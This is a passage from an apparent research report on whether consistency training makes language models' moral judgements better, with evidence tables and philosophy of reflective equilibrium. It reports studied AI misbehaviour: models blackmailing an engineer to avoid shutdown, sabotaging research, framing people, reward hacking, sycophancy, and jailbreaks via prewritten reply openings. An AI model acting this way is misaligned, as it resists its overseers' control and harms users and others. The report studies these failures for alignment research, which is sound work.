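The formula holds for one small step. The overlaps change as the weights do, and most training programs rescale the step for each weight, which gives some entries of the dot product more influence than others. The formula still shows what carry-over depends on. The model has to represent what makes the cases morally alike, and that representation has to affect its verdicts, or the overlaps will depend on something else, such as vocabulary. Something has to determine which judgement changes in a conflict, or the updates from different conflicts will cancel out. To handle conflicts it wasn't trained on, the model must also treat an inconsistency as a reason to revise. Later training must not undo the change.

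### A likeness that affects the verdict

An older worry was that training doesn't carry over even to statements that strictly follow from what the model was taught. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that the models could not answer questions that required "B is A", a failure they called the reversal curse. In this report's terms, the two statements had almost no overlap.

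That result is now mainly of historical interest. Even those models could reverse a fact that appeared in their prompt, so they were able to make the inference. Later researchers removed much of the failure by also training on reversed text. The result is still a reason to train on a conflict from both directions, with the doctor mentioned first in some examples and the lawyer first in others.

Moral likeness raises a different difficulty, because a model can represent a feature without using it to reach its verdict. Suppose an internal state records whether the listener still has a decision to make. If changing that state doesn't change the verdict on the lie, weights that act only through it contribute nothing to ∇*z*, and so nothing to the overlap. The ladders of outcomes described earlier suggest that this happens, since the models could rank two rungs but often didn't apply the ranking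 when they compared each rung with something else.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained internal states as well as answers. They paired a plain question with a version that had misleading text around it, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. Training then made the model treat the second version as the untrained model treated the first. One method matched the output. Three others matched activations, the numbers a model computes at each of its layers while it reads. In one of these, the loss at each layer is

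1 − cos( *h*(plain), *h*(misleading) ),

averaged over the words that the two versions share, where *h* is a list of activations and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

To test whether the trained states affected answers, the researchers copied a single activation from the middle layers of a trained model into the untrained one. They used multiple-choice questions that the trained model got right but on which the untrained model had followed the user's wrong suggestion. The copied activation recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy. This is good evidence that training changed something the answer depends on, and not only the wording of the reply. However, the questions were factual, and the model had only about four billion weights.

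They also tested whether training against one weakness helped with others. The table gives their results for Gemma-3-27B, and lower is better in every column. Sycophancy is relative to the untrained model. The jailbreak column gives the success rate of harmful requests. Frustration is a score from 0 to 10 for replies that resemble distress after a user keeps rejecting the model's work. The last column gives the rise in compliance with harmful requests when an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely".

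| Trained against | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks | Frustration | Prewritten openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy (activations) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks (output) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration (output) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training against frustration raised the success rate of harmful requests from 49% to 87%. The model had apparently learned to stay calm and keep helping, which suits a user who rejects a draft but not one who asks for a weapon. Gautam and colleagues conclude that consistency training on one problem helps with another when both need the same correction, and can backfire when they need opposite ones. The overlap formula implies the same result, since a large overlap transfers a correction to the new case whether or not it is appropriate there.

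In the jailbreak row, training against jailbreaks did not make this model more resistant to them but more than halved sycophancy, so the drop in sycophancy can't simply be a successful fix that spread. With only one model and one method per row, the pattern is weak evidence.

A test with personas comes closer to the carry-over we want. If a prompt contains enough harmless facts about a notorious person's life, a model may start to speak as that person. The researchers trained Gemma to ignore such facts about Hitler, then tested it on 43 other figures, real and fictional. Matching outputs stopped the model from adopting any of their identities and left its behavior with harmless figures intact. One of the activation methods also stopped the adoption, but its effect spread too far and made the model's answers worse when the figure was benign.

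For the doctor and the lawyer, matching all the activations would be a mistake. A user's stray remark is irrelevant to a factual question, so a model loses nothing by processing the question as if the remark weren't there. But the difference between a doctor and a lawyer matters for many questions, and may matter for this one. If training made the two internal states identical, the model could no longer draw a distinction that it might need. A developer could instead match only the part of the state that records the supposed likeness. If *u* is a direction that tracks whether the listener relies on the speaker, the loss would be

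( *u* · *h*(doctor) − *u* · *h*(lawyer) )².

This requires first finding *u* and showing that verdicts depend on it. It would do nothing if the model already represents the two listeners as equally reliant but ignores this when it gives a verdict. In that case, training has to change how the model uses the representation to reach a verdict.

### Why reasons travel further than verdicts

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 conflicts, and each moves the adviser's log-odds by 0.0075. These changes add up to 0.75 if they all go in the same direction, but typically to only about 0.075 if each is equally likely to go up or down. The squared penalty resolves each conflict in favour of the more certain judgement, so one conflict may end in permission and the next in prohibition without a shared reason. The model can then become consistent on every trained pair while its judgements on new cases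 hardly change.

A stated principle could make the pushes agree. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discuss a Model Spec before the usual training on sample answers. Two models trained on identical sample answers could end up with different values, depending on which Model Spec their documents had discussed. In the formula, the earlier documents had changed the overlaps.

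*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that it is about to be shut down and can blackmail the engineer responsible. The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three such dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

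| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good conduct in nearly the same situation had little effect. The effect was far larger when the replies also explained why the conduct was right. To produce those replies, the researchers added instructions, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, and removed those instructions before training. The AI always behaved well in both sets, so its conduct can't explain the difference in results. But the reasons alone may not explain it either, because the added instructions also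 brought particular values into the replies.

The advice in the last row is further from the test, because the model neither faces the dilemma nor acts. It only advises a user who describes a situation in which breaking a rule or escaping oversight would serve a reasonable goal. Training on this advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that closely resembled the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. For the doctor and the lawyer, this is encouraging, because it shows that training a model on what to say about other people's choices can change what the model does.

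The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last stage of preparing it, Claude was given the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, and rewrote each reply. Without that stage, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The rewriting may have corrected some verdicts as well as improving the reasons, so the second and third rows of the table isolate the value of reasons better than this figure does.

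Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to understand fully why their methods work, but the formula suggests one possibility. When training covers a written reply, every word adds a term to the sum, so a bare verdict on the lawyer adds one term and a 200-word explanation adds about 200. The weights that make the model write that a client still has a decision to make probably also matter when it considers a patient choosing between surgery and radiotherapy, whereas the weights that make it write "no" matter for every yes-or-no question.

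None of this training used inconsistency feedback. The constitution specified the values and Claude supplied example answers, so the developers had decided which judgement to revise before training began. The tests also let the model write before it acted, so its immediate verdicts may have changed less than its conduct did. In the published example, the trained model works through five options at length before it decides to accept the shutdown.

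Training directly on the test situation made the training look more successful than it was. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model whose training had included dilemmas like the one in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer training.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey was less optimistic about alignment training in general. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The note sets research priorities and does not report an experiment, but it comes from people who investigate failures in current models.

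In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used and in long simulated conversations. Those failures have public tests with agreed answers, so agents can try many methods and keep the ones that also work on new cases, but no such test exists for the doctor's lie.

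The three accounts are consistent if a revision can carry over to new cases but doesn't do so by default. Kutasov and colleagues found that the obvious training carried over poorly, and they got their best results after trying many versions of the data. A developer who removes a few hundred conflicts by rewarding matching verdicts is closer to the training that carried over poorly.

### Conflicts that nobody points out

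So far, carry-over has meant that a changed verdict spreads to similar cases. A model could also learn from inconsistency feedback to look for conflicts and resolve them. It would then revise judgements about promises or animals even if its training concerned only lies.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI needs both capability and disposition to extend a concept to unfamiliar cases. It must be able to reason about a new case in a way people would endorse on reflection, and it must actually reason that way. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability anyway, so he worries mainly about disposition. A model might accurately predict how people would extend the concept of honesty to a new situation and still act on a different concept.

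He says "human-like" rather than "correct" because some questions may have no single right answer. His example is whether we may use pigs in medical experiments. Existing moral practice might extend to that case in several consistent ways, and people may care which one an AI chooses even if none is logically better than the others. If he is right, a model can't find the answer just by removing inconsistencies. It also has to learn which differences people treat as relevant, much as someone joining a culture does.

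The model could often just ask people, and Carlsmith thinks that many philosophical mistakes would be harmless or easy to correct. His hard case is manipulation. Suppose an AI is trying to determine whether a certain way of persuading somebody is acceptable, and can predict that the person will approve if it words the question one way and object if it words it another. To choose the wording, the AI must already make the judgement about manipulation that it was trying to settle by asking.

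The evidence on language models mostly supports the emphasis on disposition. The models that could rank the rungs of a ladder but didn't use the ranking had the capability and lacked the disposition. But one-sided training on cultural values also left models unable to recognise which answer expressed the opposing value. Training can therefore reduce capability, so we can't assume that a model still has it after its developers have given it firm views.

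Some of Carlsmith's readers thought he had understated the difficulty. One pointed out that much human philosophy must be wrong, since philosophers disagree so widely, and that training an AI on one tradition would impose it on everyone else. Another warned against building reflective equilibrium into the definition of good philosophy, since some philosophers reject it as a method. That objection also applies to inconsistency feedback, because someone who thinks moral knowledge rests on a few secure foundations will not want a well-founded judgement revised merely because it fits badly with many others.

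A model has to notice a new conflict before it can resolve it. According to work on value generalisation, the ability to extend human values correctly to unprecedented situations, people often notice such conflicts without verbal thought. An experienced nurse may sense that a case is unusual before she can say why. In this account, a person first registers that the usual description doesn't fit, then finds the features that matter, and then weighs them in words. Language models do well at the weighing because they have read a great deal of moral argument. They are thought to be weaker at the two earlier steps, and transcripts of people reasoning aloud may not teach those steps because they record little of them.

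Plato is said to have defined a human being as a featherless biped, and Diogenes to have responded by holding up a plucked chicken. In an informal trial, someone described the chicken to Claude Fable 5 as a small, pale fellow whom Diogenes held by the neck and called too stupid to be human. The model replied that the fellow was clearly human. Most people given only that description would probably say the same, so this is weak evidence of a defect particular to the model. But it shows how much a judgement can depend on the description. If someone describes a patient as "beyond help", a model may not consider that she still has a will to change.

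A model also may not need to write about a conflict to notice it. Even a direct answer involves a lot of computation that never appears as text, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such a model might detect a conflict and adjust its verdict before it writes the first word. Whether any model does this with moral conflicts is unknown.

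If every pair of conflicting judgements in the training set ended with one judgement changed, the model could learn to revise even when a conflict is only apparent. The training set therefore also needs false conflicts, like those used as a control for sycophancy, where the right response is to keep both judgements.

### What later training can undo

Developers usually keep training a model after a revision, for example to teach it coding or a warmer manner. Each later training step also changes the log-odds of the revised cases, and the same formula describes that change.

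Suppose a revision lowers the model's probability of permitting the doctor's lie from 0.9 to 0.2, a change of about 3.6 in log-odds. If raters later favour gentler letters to frightened patients, and each comparison raises the log-odds of permitting the lie by 0.01, about 360 comparisons will undo the revision. This can happen even if no comparison mentions lying, because it is enough that the weights behind a gentle tone overlap with those behind permission for a comforting lie.

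Kutasov and colleagues found that a change can last through further training. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on documents about the constitution, and gave all four the same further reinforcement learning. The three versions trained on the documents started out better behaved and stayed ahead throughout. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, so we learn little about what would happen after months of training on something unrelated to honesty or slightly at odds with it.

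A revision can also hold in some contexts and not in others. Gautam and colleagues studied models that had learned to behave harmfully under a particular system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The models behaved well without the prompt, but the harmful behaviour returned when the prompt or a close paraphrase was present. Training the models to answer under the prompt as they did without it reduced harmful answers to nearly zero, including under paraphrases.

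Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the fictional dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, a gap that Kutasov and colleagues also found in Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who tested a revision only by asking for "Claude's" view of the doctor might be measuring the model's knowledge of a character.

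### An experiment on carry-over

The experiment outlined earlier, which trains one copy of a model on real conflicts and another on false ones, could test these requirements together if it had more arms. The panel that judges which pairs conflict would also group the pairs by the reason the cases are alike, such as reliance on a professional. Some groups would be left out of training entirely, because a tenth kind of adviser is hardly a new case for a model trained on nine others. Five copies of the model would then receive equal amounts of training.

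| Copy | What the training rewards | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Matching verdicts on conflicting pairs, whichever verdict changes | The effect of the inconsistency signal |
| False conflict | Matching verdicts on pairs that people judge compatible | A general push towards uniform answers |
| Resolution | One chosen verdict for each conflicting pair | The effect of settling which judgement yields |
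| Resolution with reason | The same verdict and a short explanation | The effect of reasons |
| Other training | Good answers on unrelated subjects | Drift from training of any kind |

The model could choose the verdicts by reasoning about each conflict, and the panel could remove any that plainly miss a relevant difference. This would be a small version of Carlsmith's proposal to let AI systems reflect towards an equilibrium, perhaps modifying themselves in a contained setting, and study where they end up.

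The new cases should be of four kinds:

- The reason applies and the wording is familiar, as with the financial adviser who lies to a worried saver.
- The reason applies but the wording is not familiar. A surveyor assures a nervous buyer that the roof is sound, knowing that it leaks, and the question never uses the word "lie".
- The wording is familiar but the reason does not apply, as with the friend who lies about a surprise party.
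- Two judgements conflict on another subject, as when a model condemns breaking a promise to a friend but permits breaking the same promise to a stranger.

Suppose training has led the model to reject both the doctor's lie and the lawyer's. If it has learned only to react to the word "lie", it will also reject the adviser's lie and the friend's, but not what the surveyor did. If it has learned that professionals must not deceive people who rely on them, it will reject what the adviser and the surveyor did, but not the friend's lie. Only a model that has learned to treat inconsistency as a reason to revise its judgements should also become more consistent about promises.

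The experimenters would test every copy in new sessions that mention no conflict, both with and without a chain of thought. In the conflict copy, either judgement may change, so they should measure whether verdicts on similar new cases move closer together, not whether they become stricter or more lenient. With 200 independent new cases per copy, if 30% of verdicts changed after real conflicts and 20% after false ones, the difference would be about 2.3 standard errors, just enough to take seriously. Detecting a smaller difference would require more cases, and repeating the training several times would show how much the results depend on chance.

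With an open-weight model, researchers could also calculate the overlaps before training and predict how far each new verdict should move. If the surveyor's case starts with almost no overlap but its verdict moves as far as the adviser's, the training must have created the overlap. That would be much better evidence that the model has learned the reason than a high score on cases that resembled the trained ones from the start.

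Waiting six hours, as in the experiment on people, would test nothing in a model whose weights stay fixed, so the equivalent of a delay is more training. The experimenters should give every copy a further round of ordinary training on coding and helpfulness, including kind letters to patients, and test it at several points along the way. They should also repeat the questions under different system prompts and with the AI under another name. If the doctor's verdict holds through the further training but reverts under an old system prompt, the model has learned to give the new answer only in some contexts and has kept the old one in others.

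## Does greater consistency make value judgements better?

A revision could pass every test in that experiment and still make the model worse, because none of the tests checks whether the new verdicts are right. Greater consistency tends to improve judgements when most are sound and the mistakes are scattered, but it makes mistakes harder to correct when they all lean in the same direction.

Suppose a model answers five wordings of the same question, each answer is independently right with probability 0.7, and training then makes all five match the majority. The shared answer is right with probability 0.84. If each answer had been right with probability 0.3, the shared answer would be right with probability 0.16. A model that faced equal numbers of both kinds of question would become perfectly consistent, but its average accuracy would stay at 50%.

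### Steadier verdicts without better judgement

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues expected a model that learned to argue well about moral questions to also judge them well. They had a language model extract 185 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and write each in logical notation, with a description of the situation *P* and two duties *D*₁ and *D*₂. A program kept only the 156 dilemmas in which *P* was compatible with each duty separately but not with both together, which ruled out easy compromises. The notation treats both duties as absolute, so it can't express that preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise.

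A small Gemma-4 model then argued each dilemma from the standpoint of one of five ethical theories, writing eight answers at a time. The same model compared all 28 pairs of answers in both orders and picked the better argument. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training made the winning answers more probable. This training applied only to the visible answers, not to the chains of thought before them.

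| What the tests measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Siding with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Finding the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model had learned a different style of answering, with far more words such as "must" and "should" and fewer such as "because" and "even if". Of all the stylistic features measured, the reward favoured words like "must" the most. The model still acknowledged the difficulty of the dilemmas, calling them ambiguous slightly more often than before.

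The inconsistency in the third row, siding with whichever party to a quarrel is narrating, is a more serious self-contradiction than sensitivity to the order of two options. So part of the result is that one kind of consistency did not lead to another. Nor did consistency across orderings extend to the model's other job, comparing arguments written by people. There, its preference changed with the order in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% afterwards.

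A low rate of reversals is also easy to obtain without training. Four worked examples in the prompt reduced reversals to 2.1% and siding with the narrator to 26.8%, but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. Four arbitrary examples cut reversals almost as far, to 4.3%, but left siding with the narrator at 48.8%.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to use the premise that is easiest to obtain, which is the one in the prompt. If a user writes that a patient could not have coped with the truth and asks whether the doctor was right to lie, the model bases its verdict on that claim without evaluating the evidence for it. They did not test this explanation.

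The study shows that a model can become steadier while its judgement stays the same or gets slightly worse. It doesn't show that training for consistency lowers accuracy, because the reward was for argument quality. The drop on fables was only 3.1 percentage points, and finding a fable's moral is partly a test of reading. Each version of the training ran once, although two variants, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the chain of thought, also made the model steadier without improving its judgement. The model could reason before answering in every test, so the study didn't test direct answers.

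### How agreement can strengthen a bad starting value

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested what consistency training does to a model that starts out bad. They made 108 faulty models by giving open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training in 602 runs.

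In five of the methods, the model generates its own training answers, for example by drawing three answers and keeping the one it finds most probable, or by writing a draft and then improving it. The other two, like the methods of Gautam and colleagues, train the model to treat a prompt altered to invite the fault like the plain version, by matching either its activations or its output across the two prompts. The table's last two columns give the average change in the rate of the fault, in percentage points.

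| Fault | What the faulty model does | Runs in which the fault declined | Change, matching activations | Change, matching output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Games the test instead of doing the task | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | Gives harmful answers on many subjects after training on bad advice in one | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | Rates a restaurant by whether the review mentions ambiance | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
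| Sycophancy | Confirms a user's wrong answer to a sum | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Gautam and colleagues had nearly eliminated sycophancy in a Gemma model by matching activations, but the same kind of training made sycophancy worse in Africa and Mani's experiments. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Earlier researchers used ordinary models, whose answers to plain prompts were mostly sound, so training spread the sound answers. Africa and Mani

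started with models that were already sycophantic, so training spread the sycophancy instead.

The reason lies in what these methods take as their target. Let *a* be the rate of a fault under the plain prompt and *b* its rate under the altered one. Training moves *b* towards *a*. The fault declines if *a* is lower than *b*, and it grows if *a* is higher, because the target is whatever the model already says. (It isn't obvious how a model can be sycophantic about a plain sum that contains no claim to agree with. These models had learned sycophancy by confirming users' correct answers, so perhaps they went on confirming out of habit.)

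The same thing could happen to a moral judgement. Suppose a model permits the doctor's lie with probability 0.9 when asked the question alone, and 0.5 when the prompt includes the patient's protest at having been deceived. A developer who regards the protest as only a change of wording will train the model to raise the second probability towards 0.9. If the protest had led the model to take account of a sound objection, the training removes that objection's effect on the judgement.

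Some methods generate several answers and train the model on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that if the probability of a fault never falls as the score rises, this selection can't reduce the share of faulty answers and usually increases it. If the probability never rises with the score, selection can't increase the share and usually reduces it. For example, if 60% of a model's answers are faulty, it keeps the highest-scoring of three, and faulty answers always score higher than sound ones, then 1 − 0.4³ = 94% of the training answers will be faulty. If faulty answers always score lower, 0.6³ = 22% will be. When the score is the model's own confidence, a bad value that the model holds confidently falls under the first case, so selection usually makes it more common.

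In the experiments, though, *η* mostly varied by less than ten percentage points. Training on a single answer per prompt reduced reward hacking about as well as choosing among many, so much of that improvement came from training the model on its own answers to new prompts, regardless of their scores. But training on one plain answer per prompt left sycophancy almost unchanged, at −0.7 points, while keeping the most confident answer raised it by 4.2 points and having the model improve its own drafts raised it by 7.8.

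Africa and Mani's explanation is that consistency training suppresses faults that vary with the prompt and amplifies stable ones. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed template of validation and praise, whereas reward hacking took many forms. To measure this, they compared the training answers that a small and a large Llama model produced for the same prompts. The answers diverged about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Differences between two models only indirectly show how stable either one is, so this result supports the explanation but does not prove it.

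The finding may not apply well to current chat models. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama models that had only learned to continue text, but fell by 0.2 points in the versions trained to follow instructions. Some effects also reversed in the largest models, where emergent misalignment disappeared and reward hacking grew, but those results come from single runs. The sycophancy test used arithmetic, so nobody has yet shown the effect for a moral judgement. A side effect is more worrying for ordinary use. On a separate test, the average score for complying with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

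If the explanation is right, inconsistency feedback is least useful where a model most needs correcting. If the model expresses a bad value however the question is worded, its answers never conflict. Its answers do conflict when it expresses the bad value in response to nearly every wording, but then the few good answers look like the errors.

### Coherent sets of bad values

Philosophers have made a similar objection to reflective equilibrium. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that people's confidence in their initial moral beliefs is no reason to think those beliefs credible, so making them consistent may yield only a coherent fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the extreme case of someone who judges that killing at random is morally required. If this person is calm, informed and disinterested, the judgement qualifies as a starting point, because Rawls set no condition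 on the content of such judgements.

Defenders reply that the justification comes from the process. A person who has examined many principles and the arguments for them usually has a more credible view than one who has not, even if some people still end up with terrible views. A scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism can also go through the motions of research, and that doesn't discredit research. The reply seems right about people who have done the reflecting. It offers little support to a model that has only learned to make pairs of answers match, because that process involved no arguments.

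*Directly Plausible Principles* (Nye 2015) describes a more realistic case, in which a slaveholder's judgements about slavery depend systematically on race. Showing him more cases would not help, because he would judge them all by the same standard. If someone told him that two of his verdicts conflicted, he would name race as the relevant difference and apply that distinction to every further case. The distinction would be indefensible even though it would pass any test of consistent use.

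Nye thinks the slaveholder might change his mind if somebody asked him what race, considered by itself, is. It is a set of traits, such as skin colour and hair texture, that come from having ancestors in a certain region, and when it is described that way, it is hard to believe that it could matter morally. The slaveholder might then fall back on a claim about intellectual ability. Thomas Jefferson answered that kind of claim in 1809 by pointing out that Isaac Newton understood more than other people but was not therefore lord of their persons or property.

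Nye concludes that ethics should rest on principles that seem true in their own right once we have spelled out exactly what they say. Judgements about cases can suggest or clarify such principles, but a conflict between a principle and our intuitions about cases "is never in itself a reason to reject it". This is a form of foundationalism, which McMahan (2013), in *Moral Intuition*, defines as the view that some beliefs are justified independently of their relations to others. Its rival, coherentism, holds that a belief is justified only by how well it fits with other beliefs.

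Peter Singer is more hostile to intuitions. In a 1974 passage that McMahan quotes, he suggests that our particular moral judgements probably derive from discarded religions, warped views of sex, and customs that once helped a group to survive, so it would be best to "forget all about" them. He later added an argument from evolution. Our ancestors knew violence like pushing a man to his death, but not diverting a train, which would explain why pushing horrifies us more. If such reactions are left over from our evolutionary history, he argues in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), it isn't clear why they should carry any normative force. In *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism* (2005), he concludes that we should not test moral theories by reflective equilibrium.

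These critics also object to a milder version of reflective equilibrium, in which intuitions carry some weight but can be overruled, because it still treats an intuition about a verdict as direct support for a theory. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes this point about theories of rational choice in *How to not do decision theory backwards*.

One good reply, from McMahan, is that even writers who deny intuitions any authority, including Singer, often build their arguments on common intuitions. Sandberg (2011) similarly defends reflective equilibrium partly by examining the method Singer uses in *Practical Ethics*. McMahan also considers the comparison with physics, which overturned much of common sense. Physics has the authority to do that because it lets us predict and control nature. No moral theory has a comparable record, so he thinks we are seldom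 obliged to give up a compelling intuition because it conflicts with a theory. He is sympathetic to foundationalism but still grants some intuitions presumptive authority, so a foundationalist need not discard judgements about cases.

Nye's case for examining a distinction directly still holds after these replies, because a coherentist can accept it. It also shows a gap in inconsistency feedback. A model that treats the doctor and the lawyer differently because the patient has nothing left to decide may apply this distinction perfectly. Somebody still has to ask whether having a decision to make is what gives a person a claim to the truth. Comparing verdicts will not raise that question, because it is about a single principle.

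### More than one equilibrium

Conscientious people may also reach different equilibria. If two people hold conflicting but coherent views, coherence seems to justify both, and critics conclude that the method leads to relativism. The same person may also reach different equilibria at different times, or find that several combinations of principles and judgements fit together equally well. The training methods described earlier created the same problem for a model. Starting from the same two judgements about lying, they produced probabilities of permitting the lies that ranged from 0.40 to 0.97.

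The variety comes partly from how judgements are weighted. In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight notes that a single deeply held judgement might outweigh many minor ones, but that enough minor ones might outweigh it. He wants the person reflecting to settle this while reflecting, whereas for a model, the person who writes the loss function settles it beforehand.

T. M. Scanlon answers the charge of relativism by arguing that we can accept that someone has reflected conscientiously without accepting that their conclusions are justified. We should look for where their reasoning diverged from ours. Perhaps they began with different judgements, gave up one that we kept, or never considered a principle that persuaded us. At each point we can ask who chose better. If we find nothing to criticise in either person's reasoning, Scanlon would say that the two views are equally justified,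 which is a pluralist conclusion but no less objective than the conclusion that one is better justified. Rawls was even less worried about relativism, and called the study of reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths.

Scanlon's inquiry is easier to carry out on a model than on a person, since a developer can restore the starting weights and repeat the training. Suppose she trains twenty copies on the same conflicts in different orders. If nineteen copies forbid the doctor's lie, but only eleven forbid the lawyer's and nine permit it, the verdict on the lawyer's lie depends on the order of training, and she should not present it as the result of reflection. She can then look for the conflict after which the copies diverged.

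Agreement among the copies would be weaker evidence than it looks, because they all began with the same weights. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog concedes that careful reasoning may only make an AI more coherent, leaving it in error if its starting points are wrong. One check he proposes is whether different models converge. That is better than comparing copies, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so a prejudice common in that text will look like a consensus.

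### The wide reply, and what it asks of developers

Wide reflective equilibrium answers most of these objections by incorporating them. If psychologists show that the order in which cases are presented affects our judgements, we add their findings to our background theories and correct for order. If Singer convinces us that an intuition is an evolutionary leftover, we can exclude it at the start or give it up later.

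Singer called the method "close to vacuous", and Joseph Raz said that it only returns us to the usual philosophical argument about the merits of different theories. Scanlon concedes most of this criticism, but he says the method does rule out treating one class of judgements as justified in advance and leaving out any class of considered judgements. Nye's confidence in clarified principles breaks the first rule, and Singer's advice to forget particular judgements breaks the second. The method is therefore not empty, because it rules out positions that philosophers hold.

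*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* proposes that developers use this method deliberately. Its complaint is that they mostly judge a model by whether its outputs match human values, when they should also judge the procedure that produced them. The proposal has a constitution go through four stages:

1. Experts and members of the public supply provisional principles.
2. People with different interests judge how the AI should behave in specific scenarios.
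3. Ethical theory, law and psychology serve to criticise both the principles and the judgements.
4. Conflicts lead to changes on either side, so a model's answer to a hard case can cause people to rewrite a principle.

According to the proposal, the fourth stage was missing from practice in 2025. The proposal suggests detecting conflicts with a running score of how well the model's judgements, the principles and the background theories cohere. This score could act as a "moral loss function". If incoherence persisted, people would review the constitution.

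Using the score to flag possible problems seems sensible, but using it as a training loss is riskier, because gradient descent would lower it in whatever way was easiest. When Pres, Ruis and colleagues rewarded a model for agreement between its rule and its conduct, it sometimes achieved agreement by stating a rule that no longer covered what it did. The proposal also warns that a score spanning several ethical theories may produce superficial agreement. It recommends treating rival theories as separate equilibria, each internally coherent.

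Background theories are supposed to provide the independent check that narrow equilibrium lacks, but it is hard to say what would count as independent in a language model. Suppose a person thinks nobody should be very badly off, and supports this with two theories: that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. If she believes the second theory only because it leads to the conclusion she wanted, the theories add no support. If we ask a model for the theory behind its verdict on the doctor, it produces both from the same weights and may well tailor one to the other. The same concern applies to De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' model, which graded its own arguments.

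The proposal acknowledges that the comparison with people is limited in this respect. In its account, the designers do the reflecting and can consult clinical research, patients and the law. It describes the model's equilibrium as a functional simulation. On that reading, inconsistency feedback is useful to people revising a model's principles, but there is less reason to regard it as a way for the model to justify its own principles.

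### Do moral truths fit together?

In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) doubts that a conflict between moral beliefs is a sign that something is wrong. Most defenders and critics of reflective equilibrium assume that it is.

He starts with why consistency is useful in other subjects. Truths about geography form a system. If New York is east of San Francisco, then San Francisco is west of New York, and anyone who asserts one and denies the other has made a mistake. These truths are also redundant. Imagine a noughts-and-crosses grid with a single cross, and a list of true statements about where the cross is and is not. If we lose the statement that it isn't in the third column, we can work it out from the others. A model could in principle use such connections to fill gaps in its training data and to catch errors, as a detective catches a liar whose story eventually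 contradicts something the detective knows.

Value pluralists, such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, hold that there are many distinct values, that some of them are incompatible, and that no common unit or fixed ranking settles every conflict. On their view, truthfulness and kindness conflict by their nature, not just because time is short. It can be true both that the doctor ought to tell the patient in view of honesty and that the doctor ought not to in view of mercy.

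Queloz argues that discovering such a conflict need not lower our confidence in either belief. We learn that we face a dilemma and must decide what matters more in this case. We still care about the value we override, so we feel regret and may apologise or make amends. For example, a doctor who tells a patient the truth and then stays with them for an hour is still acting out of mercy.

We can put the consequence for training in terms of probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that at least one of two judgements is mistaken. If they are factual claims that contradict each other, that chance rises to 100%. If they are judgements about values, some sound pairs will conflict too. Say that conflicts occur in 60% of pairs that contain a mistake and in 30% of pairs that don't. After we find a conflict, the chance of a mistake is

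(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.33.

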